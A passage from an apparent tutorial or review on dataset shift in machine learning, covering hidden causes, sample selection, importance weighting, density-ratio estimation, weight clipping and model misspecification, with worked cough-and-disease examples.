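| Coughing patients who are ill, from P(Y\|X) | 25% | 32% |

Every row has changed without a mechanism shift, because smokers and non-smokers each fall ill and cough exactly as often as before. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that P(X, Y|U) stays fixed in such cases, but that an analyst who cannot observe U cannot make use of this.

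P(Y|X) changes because it is an average over the hidden groups:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, u) · P(u|x), summed over all values u

Among coughing patients, 36% of smokers and 12% of non-smokers are ill, in both training and deployment. But smokers make up 54% of coughing patients in training and 82% in deployment, so the overall rate of illness among coughing patients is higher in deployment.

Neither standard assumption gives the right answer, which is that 32% of coughing patients are ill. An analyst who assumes covariate shift keeps the old figure of 25%. One who assumes target shift attributes all the additional coughing to the disease, estimates its prevalence at 29% instead of 15%, and concludes that 54% of coughing patients are ill, so here the target-shift correction is worse than none. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022)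 derive the error of each assumption for hidden groups in general. They argue that the error disappears only if there is no shift, although errors from different groups could cancel by coincidence. They also show that a correction can be possible if a proxy for U and other variables are recorded in training.

A hidden cause does less damage the better the input reveals it. If a chest scan showed with certainty who smoked, P(u|x) would be 0 or 1 in both populations and P(Y|X) would not change. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, simulate patients whose age affects both the disease and the measurements. Although the deployment population is older, the shift is close to covariate shift, and a flexible classifier still performs well without the patients' ages.

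### Selection into the training sample

Sometimes the training data come from the population in which people will use the model, but not everyone had the same chance of entering the sample. Let S = 1 for those who entered. The training distribution P is then the distribution among people with S = 1, and Q is the distribution in the whole population. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(y|x) = Q(y|x) · Pr(S = 1|x, y) / Pr(S = 1|x)

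P(x|y) = Q(x|y) · Pr(S = 1|x, y) / Pr(S = 1|y)

If selection depends only on X, the two selection probabilities in the top equation are equal and cancel, so P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X) and the result is covariate shift. If selection depends only on Y, the two in the bottom equation cancel, and the result is target shift. If selection depends on both, neither pair generally cancels.

The whole population here is the one from the original cough example, where 10% of people are ill, and 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people cough. Selection by cough keeps everyone who coughs and a quarter of those who don't. Selection by disease keeps everyone who is ill and a third of healthy people. The last row of the table shows the result of applying both rules.

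| Selection | Ill who cough | Healthy who cough | Coughing who are ill | Not coughing who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| By cough | 94% | 50% | 31% | 3% |
| By disease | 80% | 20% | 57% | 8% |
| By both | 94% | 50% | 57% | 8% |

Selection by both the cough and the disease is comparatively simple here, because the chance of entering the sample is one factor for the cough times another for the disease. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, analyses shifts in which Q(x, y)/P(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y. Covariate shift and target shift are the special cases in which one of the functions is constant. Tasche shows that the unlabelled deployment inputs cannot determine both functions without further assumptions, although earlier researchers had hoped to estimate both from such data and so avoid choosing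 between covariate shift and target shift.

Sometimes samples are selected purely by input. Castro and colleagues note that doctors refer patients for a skin biopsy only if the mole looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels contains few harmless-looking moles. P(Y|X) stays the same as long as the doctors decide from the image alone. It may change if they also consider family history, which the model does not receive. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies a related problem, in which labels exist only for a subset chosen by recorded features and the deployment population differs from the original one. Data on the unlabelled people in the original population then help, because they show how the subset was chosen.

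Selection can also change P(Y|X) without depending directly on either X or Y. Dockès and colleagues simulate predicting a tumour's volume from a CT scan, whose brightness depends on both the volume and the dose of a contrast agent. If patients with low doses are less likely to enter the training sample, scans of a given brightness come from smaller tumours in the sample than in the whole population. A model trained on the sample will underestimate volumes in the population.

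Even specialists can easily mislabel the kind of shift. Zhang and colleagues advised a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the start-up used students' blood for the healthy group. Zhang and colleagues call this extreme covariate shift, but selection depended on both disease and age, and age affects the blood. In the sample, blood typical of an older man nearly always came from someone ill, which is not true in the population. P(Y|X) had therefore changed, so weighting by inputs could not have corrected the data, even with many deployment samples.

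Large image datasets such as ImageNet, for years the main benchmark for image recognition, can have the same problem. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each class and paid annotators to discard poor ones, so selection depended on the image as well as the class. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) built a counterpart from LAION, a collection of web images with accompanying text, by choosing images using only that text. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the counterpart. The comparison gave every class equal weight, so different class frequencies cannot explain the loss, and P(X|Y) must differ.

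Shirali and Hardt also found that images of a given class resemble each other more closely in ImageNet than in its LAION-based counterpart, as one would expect if annotators favoured typical examples. In other versions of ImageNet, images that fewer annotators had approved looked more like those in the counterpart. However, selection in LAION also depended partly on the image, because its creators had used a model to discard images that matched their text poorly.

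### One statistical signature, several origins

The share of ill patients among those who cough may rise from 25% to 32% because more people smoke, because the disease has started to cause more coughing, or because the training sample missed some of the ill patients who cough. Butler and colleagues use this ambiguity to argue that statistical categories are not enough to choose a remedy, since a change in P(Y|X) can come from a hidden common cause, a changed mechanism or selection. If the hidden common cause is smoking, the clinic should start recording who smokes. A changed mechanism requires new labels or a recalibrated instrument, and selection requires weighting people by how likely they were to enter the sample.

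Heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the general population, but either can lead to hospital admission. In a hospital with strict admission rules, patients without asthma must have had worse heart failure to be admitted, so a model trained there predicts a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. This pattern weakens in a community hospital that admits more freely. Butler and colleagues propose weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, 1/Pr(S = 1 | asthma, heart failure), but estimating that probability requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

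Butler and colleagues' framework starts from the purpose of the prediction and the places where people will use it. The designers then draw a graph with the domain node, D, and check whether enough stable, recorded variables remain to make useful predictions before choosing a method. To help them find possible arrows from D, the framework sorts the sources of shift into changes in the population; in how institutions select, treat and measure patients; and in definitions. For example, when doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, patients with identical records could receive different labels.

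The framework depends on the accuracy of the graph, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. Several arrows may also be present at once. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies and concludes that it is still unclear when researchers can reliably identify the stable mechanisms if imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease rates all change together.

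## Importance weighting: why it works and what it requires

When a causal graph implies that P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) stays fixed, the usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight so that kinds of example more common in deployment than in training count for more. The average of the weighted losses then estimates the risk in deployment, and training can minimise it instead of the unweighted average.

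### The weighting identity

The deployment risk is a sum over all pairs (x, y). Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) gives

Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

The left side is the risk under Q. The right side is the average of the loss times the importance weight w(x, y) = Q(x, y)/P(x, y), taken under P, the distribution that supplied the labelled examples. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) takes this identity from importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution with samples from another. The identity also holds when any other quantity replaces the loss, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes, so the same weights can correct an error rate or the coverage of a prediction interval.

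The identity requires overlap, which means every pair that can occur in deployment must have positive probability in training. Without overlap, the right side omits the deployment pairs that never occur in training, and in general no weighting of the other pairs can make up for them.

The derivation does not assume a particular kind of shift, so it also covers the earlier deployment with both an outbreak and wildfire smoke, in which P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all change.

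| | Training | Deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, cough | 0.08 | 0.24 | 3.00 |
| Ill, no cough | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Healthy, cough | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.94 |
| Healthy, no cough | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Classifying every coughing patient as ill has a risk of 0.20 in training. With the weights, the risk is 0.18 × 1.94 + 0.02 × 3.00 = 0.41, which equals the risk in deployment. Known weights can therefore correct even a mechanism shift. But anyone who can fill in the deployment column already knows Q and no longer needs the training data. From the unlabelled inputs, we can learn only that 59% of patients cough.

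A little label information from deployment can replace some of this knowledge. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates Q(x, y)/P(x, y) with a small labelled sample from deployment. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) needs only two small groups of unlabelled deployment inputs with different, known proportions of positive cases. Neither method assumes a particular kind of shift.

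### What the causal graph contributes

With no supervision from deployment, the analyst has to reduce the weight to something simpler. The two factorisations of the joint distribution give two ways to do so:

w(x, y) = [Q(x)/P(x)] · [Q(y|x)/P(y|x)] = Q(x)/P(x) under covariate shift

w(x, y) = [Q(y)/P(y)] · [Q(x|y)/P(x|y)] = Q(y)/P(y) under target shift

The first equality in each line holds for every shift. The second uses the causal assumption that the conditional is fixed, which makes the second bracket equal to 1. No other step uses this assumption, and we use the graph to justify it.

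The reduction also makes overlap easier to satisfy, because only every label that occurs in deployment must be possible in training, rather than every input, as under covariate shift. Q(x)/P(x) can be estimated from unlabeled training and deployment inputs, but estimating Q(y)/P(y) without deployment labels takes an extra step, which works only if the classes produce distinguishable inputs.

Researchers can easily set the bracket to 1 without good reason. Huang and colleagues introduce their method with a breast-cancer model trained on women who attend screening. Many of these women have been screened before, so their risk is low, and Huang and colleagues say that both P(X) and P(Y|X) are biased. They then assume that P(Y|X) is fixed, which sets the bracket to 1, but their own example violates this assumption.

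### Estimating the ratio of input distributions

For a single yes-or-no input, an analyst can calculate the weights by counting. If 50% of patients cough in deployment and 26% in training, the weights under covariate shift are 0.50/0.26 = 1.92 for patients who cough and 0.50/0.74 = 0.68 for those who don't. Counting doesn't work for X-rays because no two are identical. An analyst could estimate each density separately and divide, but Huang and colleagues warn that small errors in P(x) can produce very large weights. Most methods instead estimate the ratio directly.

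One of them trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Pool n training inputs with m deployment inputs, and let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from deployment. In the pool, deployment and training inputs with the value x occur in the ratio m · Q(x) to n · P(x), so the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) should equal that ratio. Rearranging gives

Q(x)/P(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

Suppose the pool has 1,000 training patients and 500 deployment patients, and 260 of the training patients and 250 of the deployment patients cough. The classifier should give a coughing patient a probability of 250/510 = 0.49 of coming from deployment, and the formula gives 2 × 0.49/0.51 = 1.92, as before.

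The formula needs accurate probabilities, which a classifier may not provide even if it guesses the right sample most of the time. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) recommends logistic regression or another calibrated classifier, and fits it to different examples from the ones it will weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that errors do the most harm where training inputs are scarce. If c(x) should be 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.999, this error of less than one percentage point raises the odds from 99 to 999 and makes the weight about ten times too large.

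Kernel mean matching, the method Huang and colleagues propose, involves no classifier. It describes each input by a list of features Φ(x) and chooses a weight βᵢ for each training input, so that the weighted training inputs have nearly the same average features as the deployment inputs. In symbols, it minimises

‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the x′ⱼ the deployment inputs. Each weight must lie between 0 and a limit B, and the weights must average about 1. In the cough example, with the cough as the only feature, the coughing patients' weight must satisfy 0.26 · β = 0.50, which again gives 1.92. For richer inputs, a kernel function compares pairs of inputs and so stands in for a very long list of features. With a suitable kernel, only identical distributions have identical averages, and the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software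 can solve.

Huang and colleagues tested kernel mean matching on benchmark datasets after deliberately biasing the choice of training examples. It reduced the error compared with unweighted training in all 23 experiments, and in 13 it was the most accurate of the three methods compared, one of which used the true selection probabilities. Kernel mean matching can beat exact weights, probably because it balances the particular samples, while the true ratio balances them only on average. Some of the experiments selected examples by label, so the gains there provide little evidence about whether the covariate-shift assumption is safe.

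A third approach fits a function r(x) to the ratio itself. Least-squares importance fitting minimises the average squared difference between r(x) and the true weight w(x) under P. The true weight is unknown, but by the weighting identity the average of w(x) · r(x) under P equals the average of r(x) under Q, so

average of (r − w)² under P = average of r² under P − 2 · (average of r under Q) + a constant

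Both averages on the right can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. A related procedure, KLIEP, measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared difference. When the two distributions are too far apart to fit the ratio in one step, telescoping methods introduce a series of intermediate distributions, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply these ratios together. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces this work and describes direct estimation of the ratio as the dominant strategy for covariate shift.

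### Variance and effective sample size

Even perfect weights have a cost. A few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average, which then depends on chance as if the sample were smaller. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / E[w²]

Here E[w²] is the mean squared weight in training, and the approximation relies on the weights averaging 1. If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) connects this measure, which comes from importance sampling, to how well a weighted model generalises.

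In the cough example, the mean squared weight is 0.26 × 1.92² + 0.74 × 0.68² = 1.30, so the effective sample size is 1/1.30, or 77%, of the original. This is a rule of thumb, because the true loss of precision also depends on which examples the model gets wrong. Suppose the clinic estimates the error rate of a classifier that calls everyone healthy. Most of its errors are on coughing patients, who have the larger weight. The variance of the estimate is about twice what the same number of labelled deployment patients would give, so the effective sample size is about 50% of the original rather than 77%.

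The effective sample size shrinks multiplicatively as more inputs shift. If a model has 20 independent yes-or-no inputs and each shifts from 26% to 50%, a patient's weight is the product of 20 ratios, and the mean squared weight is 1.2994²⁰, or about 188. A training set of 10,000 patients then has an effective sample size of about 53, even though no single input has changed dramatically.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn the mean squared weight into a guarantee. They assume that the weights are known, that none exceeds M, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

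deployment risk ≤ weighted training loss + 2M · log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 · E[w²] · log(1/δ)/n)

Adding the logarithm of the number of models to log(1/δ) makes the bound cover every model in a finite set at once. With 10,000 examples, the single cough input and δ = 0.05, the two added terms total 0.028. With the 20 inputs, the largest weight is about 480,000 and the first added term alone is about 96, which makes the bound useless because no loss exceeds 1.

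If the weights have no upper limit, Cortes and colleagues still prove a guarantee as long as E[w²] is finite, but the error term shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes more than six times as much data instead of four times. They also prove a lower bound, which shows that the error does depend on E[w²]. Under mild conditions, with at least a small fixed probability, the weighted loss of some model in the class differs from its deployment risk by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

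If inputs are Gaussian in both training and deployment, E[w²] is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the deployment one. In simulations with mixtures of Gaussians, Cortes and colleagues found that weighted training succeeded at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. When the training data are that narrow, the rare examples far from the centre get very large weights, and a few of them determine which model is chosen.

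Reinforcement learning of language models shows this drawback in isolation, because the weights are known. A model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model. The stored answers come from the older version, but the aim is to improve the new one. Each version computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text, so an answer's importance weight is the product of its tokens' new-to-old probability ratios. This weight is exact except for small numerical differences between the software used for writing and for training. But if each token's ratio has a mean square of only 1.01, regardless of the preceding text, the weight of a 1,000-token answer has a mean square of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Common methods such as proximal policy optimisation therefore use each token's ratio separately and limit the effect of ratios far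 from 1, which introduces some bias.

### Overlap with many inputs

Large weights are hard to avoid when a model has many input features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* for comparisons of treated and untreated people, and the same mathematics applies to deployment and training inputs. If the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, their condition, strict overlap, requires every input's probability of having come from deployment to be between η and 1 − η. This keeps the weights between η/(1 − η) and (1 − η)/η, or between 1/9 and 9 if η = 0.1.

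For p uncorrelated inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, strict overlap implies that

average difference between the training and deployment means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

With η = 0.1, the two populations' inputs can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average if there are 100 inputs, and by 0.027 if there are 10,000, so the populations must be almost identical in most respects. Strict overlap also means that no classifier can tell the populations apart with an accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier trained to estimate the weights is right 99% of the time, that is therefore a warning that the weights will be extreme.

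The limit is looser if the inputs are strongly correlated, because thousands of measurements may reflect a few underlying factors. It matters less if only a few inputs have shifted. Otherwise, researchers often trim the data by dropping examples from regions where one group is rare. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share they can keep is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If that classifier is 99% accurate and η is 0.1, researchers must drop at least 90% of the pooled data, and any conclusion then applies to the remaining population rather than the one the model will serve.

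Adding inputs generally makes a fixed P(Y|X) more plausible, as when recording whether patients smoke turned the earlier hidden-cause problem into covariate shift. But each added input that differs between the populations makes overlap worse. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in studies of treatment effects.

Small weights don't guarantee success either, if the analyst has to estimate them. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study covariate shift under very favourable conditions. The input determines the label, no weight exceeds 2, and the analyst knows a simple class of models that contains a perfect classifier for deployment. (Its VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, is 1.) Even so, for any finite set of N possible inputs there is such a class for which no algorithm can always succeed unless the training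 and deployment samples together contain at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

examples, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. Ben-David (2012) gives this form in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. For images of 100 black-or-white pixels, N is 2¹⁰⁰, and with ε = δ = 0.1 the formula requires about 870 trillion examples.

This is compatible with the guarantees of Cortes and colleagues, which assume known weights. If the analyst knew the weights, and none exceeded 2, a modest labelled sample would be enough. The large data requirement comes from having to find out which inputs have become more common when nothing relates one input to another. Ben-David and Urner also give settings in which most of the required examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often easy to collect.

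Real images have more structure than this worst case, since similar images usually have the same label. Ben-David describes a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each deployment input the label of the most similar training example. The guarantee assumes that class boundaries mostly run through regions with few inputs. It needs no estimated weights, but the number of examples it requires still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* takes a less pessimistic approach by measuring how hard a particular problem is. It uses the uncertainty about deployment labels that remains after seeing both samples, which sets a lower limit on the risk of any learner.

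### Clipping the weights

The simplest remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. Suppose a group of patients makes up 0.1% of the training data and 10% of the deployment population. Each patient in the group has a weight of 100, every other patient's weight is 0.90, and the effective sample size is only 9% of the original. Clipping at 10 raises the effective sample size to 91%. But the group then accounts for about 1% of the weighted data instead of 10%, so a model that fails on these patients will look much better than it is.

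Whether clipping helps depends on why the weights are large. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Their weights were exact, and they expect clipping to help more when large weights come from estimation errors. Replacing each weight with the average for weights of similar size worked better in the same simulation, and the error fell faster than with the exact weights.

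Theory also supports clipping even when the weights are exact. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove that, for kernel ridge regression (a flexible curve-fitting method), clipping at a well-chosen threshold can make the error shrink faster than using the true weights. (Whether weighting changes the fitted model at all depends largely on whether the model class contains the true relation.) In *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) combine several training sources and raise the threshold slowly as the data grow, so clipping removes less and less. If very large weights are rare enough, the error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

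In practice the threshold is often a convention. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), for instance, clips weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles. A smoother alternative is the relative density ratio, w/(αw + 1 − α), which compares deployment with a mixture of deployment and training. This ratio never exceeds 1/α (*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2026), so setting α to 0.1 limits every weight to 10. As a result, it also underweights groups that are rare in training.

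### Weighting in a low-dimensional space

Many of the inputs that inflate the weights may have nothing to do with the label. Suppose that only one of the 20 inputs above, the cough, helps to predict the disease. A model that uses only the cough needs just two weights, 1.92 for patients who cough and 0.68 for those who don't, and its effective sample size is 77% of the original instead of 0.5%. These weights still correct for the shift, because the full weights average exactly 1.92 over all patients who cough.

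*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to cases where nobody knows in advance which features matter. The method uses the training labels to learn a representation R(x), a short list of features computed from the input. It then estimates the ratio of deployment to training probability for R(x) and trains a weighted classifier on these features. This preserves the deployment risk if R(x) is sufficient, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once R(x) is known, and if the label's distribution given R(x) is the same in both populations.

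Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, the bound on excess risk improves from about n^(−β/(2β + p)) to n^(−β/(2β + d)), where p is the number of inputs, d is the number of learned features, and β measures how smooth the relevant functions are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,100 times as much data when the rate depends on 20 inputs, but 8 times as much when it depends on two learned features. Jiao and colleagues compared four variants of the method on six synthetic and real datasets, and the full version had the highest average accuracy.

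Fang and colleagues also estimate weights from a model's internal features or from its current loss on each example. When using losses, they choose weights that make the weighted training losses resemble the losses on the small labelled deployment sample. The features change as the model learns, so the method adjusts the weights slightly at each step instead of solving a new matching problem, which makes training much faster. The argument for using internal features assumes that the original input can be recovered from them, which is rarely exactly true when there are far fewer features than input dimensions.

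A learned representation can also discard information that matters in deployment. If almost nobody in the training data smokes, a network may ignore smoking because it barely helps with prediction there. Smoking then acts as a hidden cause, as it did when the cough was the only input, and weights based on the remaining features can't correct for a rise in smoking. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this lost information in their general bound, but an analyst can't measure it directly without deployment labels.

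## When weighting changes the trained model and when it does not

Even when covariate shift holds, the training inputs cover the deployment inputs, and the weights are exact, weighted training can give the same model as ordinary training, or a less accurate one. For simple models, the outcome depends on whether the model class is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true P(Y|X). For large neural networks, it also depends on the loss function and how long training lasts.

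### Fitting a line to a curve

Hidetoshi Shimodaira proved the basic result in 2000 for parametric models, which have a fixed number of parameters. As Gogolashvili and colleagues explain, ordinary maximum likelihood training finds the model in the class that is closest to the truth on average over the training inputs, while weighted training uses the average over the deployment inputs. If the class contains the truth, both methods find it, and the weights are unnecessary. If the class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the truth, the two methods can produce very different models, and the weighted one predicts better in deployment.

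For example, suppose we fit a straight line by least squares to y = x² with no noise. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, so the importance weight is 0 for inputs below 1 and 2 for inputs above 1. With plenty of data, the unweighted and weighted fits are as follows.

| | Fitted line | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in deployment |
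|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 2x − 0.67 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Weighted | 3x − 2.17 | 0.672 | 0.0056 |

The curve's slope at x is 2x, which averages 2 over the training inputs and 3 over the deployment inputs. Weighting makes the deployment error sixteen times smaller. The weighted line fits poorly below 1, but no deployment input falls there. The unweighted line has the same error in training and deployment, so a team that watched only for a drop in accuracy would see no reason to change it.

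If the model also has a squared term, the weighted and unweighted fits both recover y = x² exactly, so weighting gains nothing. If the labels are noisy, weighting makes the fit worse, because it discards the half of the training data that lies below 1. With n training examples and noise variance s², the quadratic's expected squared error in deployment, excluding the noise itself, is about 3s²/n without weights and 6s²/n with them.

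An analyst who doesn't know whether the model class is well-specified can fit the model with and without importance weights. If the class contains the true relationship, the two fits should differ only by chance. If straight lines fitted to a large sample have slopes of 2 and 3, the true relationship is not a straight line. Both fits use only training labels, so comparing them cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) at deployment.

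### What a well-specified model loses under covariate shift

Shimodaira showed that the unweighted fit is the most precise of the weighted likelihood methods for a well-specified model, but only in the limit of large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to every possible method. They prove that once n is large enough, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most of the order of

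Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices in training and deployment, which record how sharply the average loss curves upwards around the true parameters. If the curvature in training is steep in some direction, the data determine that combination of parameters precisely. The inverse, I_P⁻¹, therefore measures the uncertainty of the estimate, and I_Q measures how much each parameter error costs in deployment. The trace, Tr, adds up the cost over all directions. It is large when deployment predictions rely on parameters that the training data leave uncertain. Without a shift, the two matrices cancel and the trace is simply the number of parameters.

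Linear regression gives a simple case. Suppose there are d independent inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training. In deployment, their means move by a vector α and their standard deviations become σ. The trace is then

‖α‖² + σ²d

If the means of ten inputs each move by one standard deviation and their spread stays the same, the trace rises from 10 to 20, so the unweighted fit needs about twice as much data as it would without the shift. Weighting would need far more data, because the mean squared weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which leaves a million examples with an effective sample size of about 45.

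Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For large enough samples, no method can guarantee a rate more than a constant factor better over all parameter values near the true ones. The bound holds even for methods that are given both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled deployment inputs can add little here. Statisticians call a method minimax optimal when its guarantee matches such a bound.

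Under misspecification the ranking reverses. Ge and colleagues show that in some cases the unweighted fit converges to the wrong parameters no matter how much data it has, while the weighted fit converges to the best ones for deployment. The weighted fit's excess risk is of the order of

Tr(G · H⁻¹) / n

where H is the curvature of the loss in deployment and G is an average over training examples that includes the square of each weight. This guarantee requires an upper limit on the weights, which the guarantee for the unweighted fit does not. If the model turns out to be well-specified after all, Tr(G · H⁻¹) is at least as large as Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹), so weighting gives the weaker guarantee. The optimality proof for weighting also covers only some specially constructed distributions and model classes, whereas the proof for the unweighted fit covers a wide range of well-specified models.

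Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to count as approximately well-specified. Even if they are, the theorem does not establish the result for neural networks in general. It assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the training data contain some information about every parameter, and a network with more parameters than examples typically violates both assumptions. Even for logistic regression with d inputs, the guarantee is proven only for sample sizes of the order of d⁴ or more, which for 20 inputs means of the order of 160,000 examples or more, though they acknowledge that this threshold may not be tight.

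### Flexible curves

Kernel ridge regression lies between straight lines and neural networks. It chooses a function f that minimises

average squared error + λ‖f‖²

where ‖f‖ measures how rough the function is and λ sets the penalty for roughness. Here a well-specified class is one in which the true function has a finite roughness.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the class is well specified and that no weight exceeds B. They prove that the unweighted method achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for many common kernels. The analyst needs to know only B, not the individual weights, but must reduce the penalty λ as B grows, because bias from smoothing can count up to B times as much in deployment as in training. For one common degree of smoothness, the best λ is proportional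 to B^(−1/3), so an eightfold increase in B halves λ.

Getting this penalty wrong can cause large deployment errors even when the class contains the true function. Ma and colleagues consider a method that minimises the training error among all functions no rougher than the true one. This hard limit works as well as a penalty when there is no shift, but they construct a series of shifted problems in which B grows like n^(2/3) and the method's worst-case deployment error never falls towards zero. On the same problems, the penalised method's error falls roughly like n^(−2/9), because it can choose functions considerably rougher than the true one and so follow the data in regions that matter in deployment but have few training examples.

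If the weights are unbounded but their mean square is at most V², Ma and colleagues weight the data, clipping the weights at √(nV²), and again prove a nearly optimal rate. They do not prove that the unweighted method fails in this case. Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, describe the unweighted method as optimal here too, but Ma and colleagues' proof in this case is for the clipped, weighted method.

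Kernel classes can also be misspecified, for instance if the class contains only smooth functions and the true relation has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that Shimodaira's conclusion also holds for kernel classes when the class contains a best approximation to the truth. The fitted function converges to the best approximation under the input distribution that the weights represent, so the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation under the training distribution.

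When the true function lies outside a kernel class, the class may have no best approximation to it, because rougher and rougher functions in the class can get closer and closer to the true one. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study such cases for a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression and gradient descent with early stopping. They prove that the weighted versions converge to the true function and derive rates for bounded and clipped weights. This is good evidence that weighting works for these problems, but it doesn't show that weighting is necessary, because Liu and Guo don't analyse the unweighted versions.

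Computing time is now less of an obstacle. Exact weighted kernel ridge regression on n training examples takes time proportional to n³, which Della Vecchia and colleagues consider impractical above about 100,000 examples. They build the fitted function from only m randomly chosen training points, which reduces the time to about m³ + m²n. With n = 100,000 and m = 1,000, this approximation takes roughly 10,000 times fewer operations. It achieves the best known convergence rates under somewhat stronger conditions on the weights than Ma and colleagues require.

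### Neural networks that fit every training example

The debate about importance weighting in neural networks began with experiments from 2018. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting the loss by class at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the network assigned more test images to the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images it labelled as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights.

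The same thing happened, but slowly, with BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but the models with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. A team that trains for the usual time may therefore still see a large effect from weighting.

In the image experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, partly restored the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training set also changed the predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate made little difference.

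These results arise because the training data are separable, meaning that the network can classify every training example correctly. A small example shows the mechanism. Put one negative training example at x = 0 and one positive example at x = 1. Give the classifier a score of a(x − t), where t is the position of the boundary and a is its steepness, and use a loss that falls exponentially as an example's score moves further to the correct side. The logistic and cross-entropy losses behave in this way for large scores. If the positive example has weight w, the total loss is

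w · e^(−a(1 − t)) + e^(−at)

For a given steepness, this is smallest at

t = 1/2 − log(w) / (2a)

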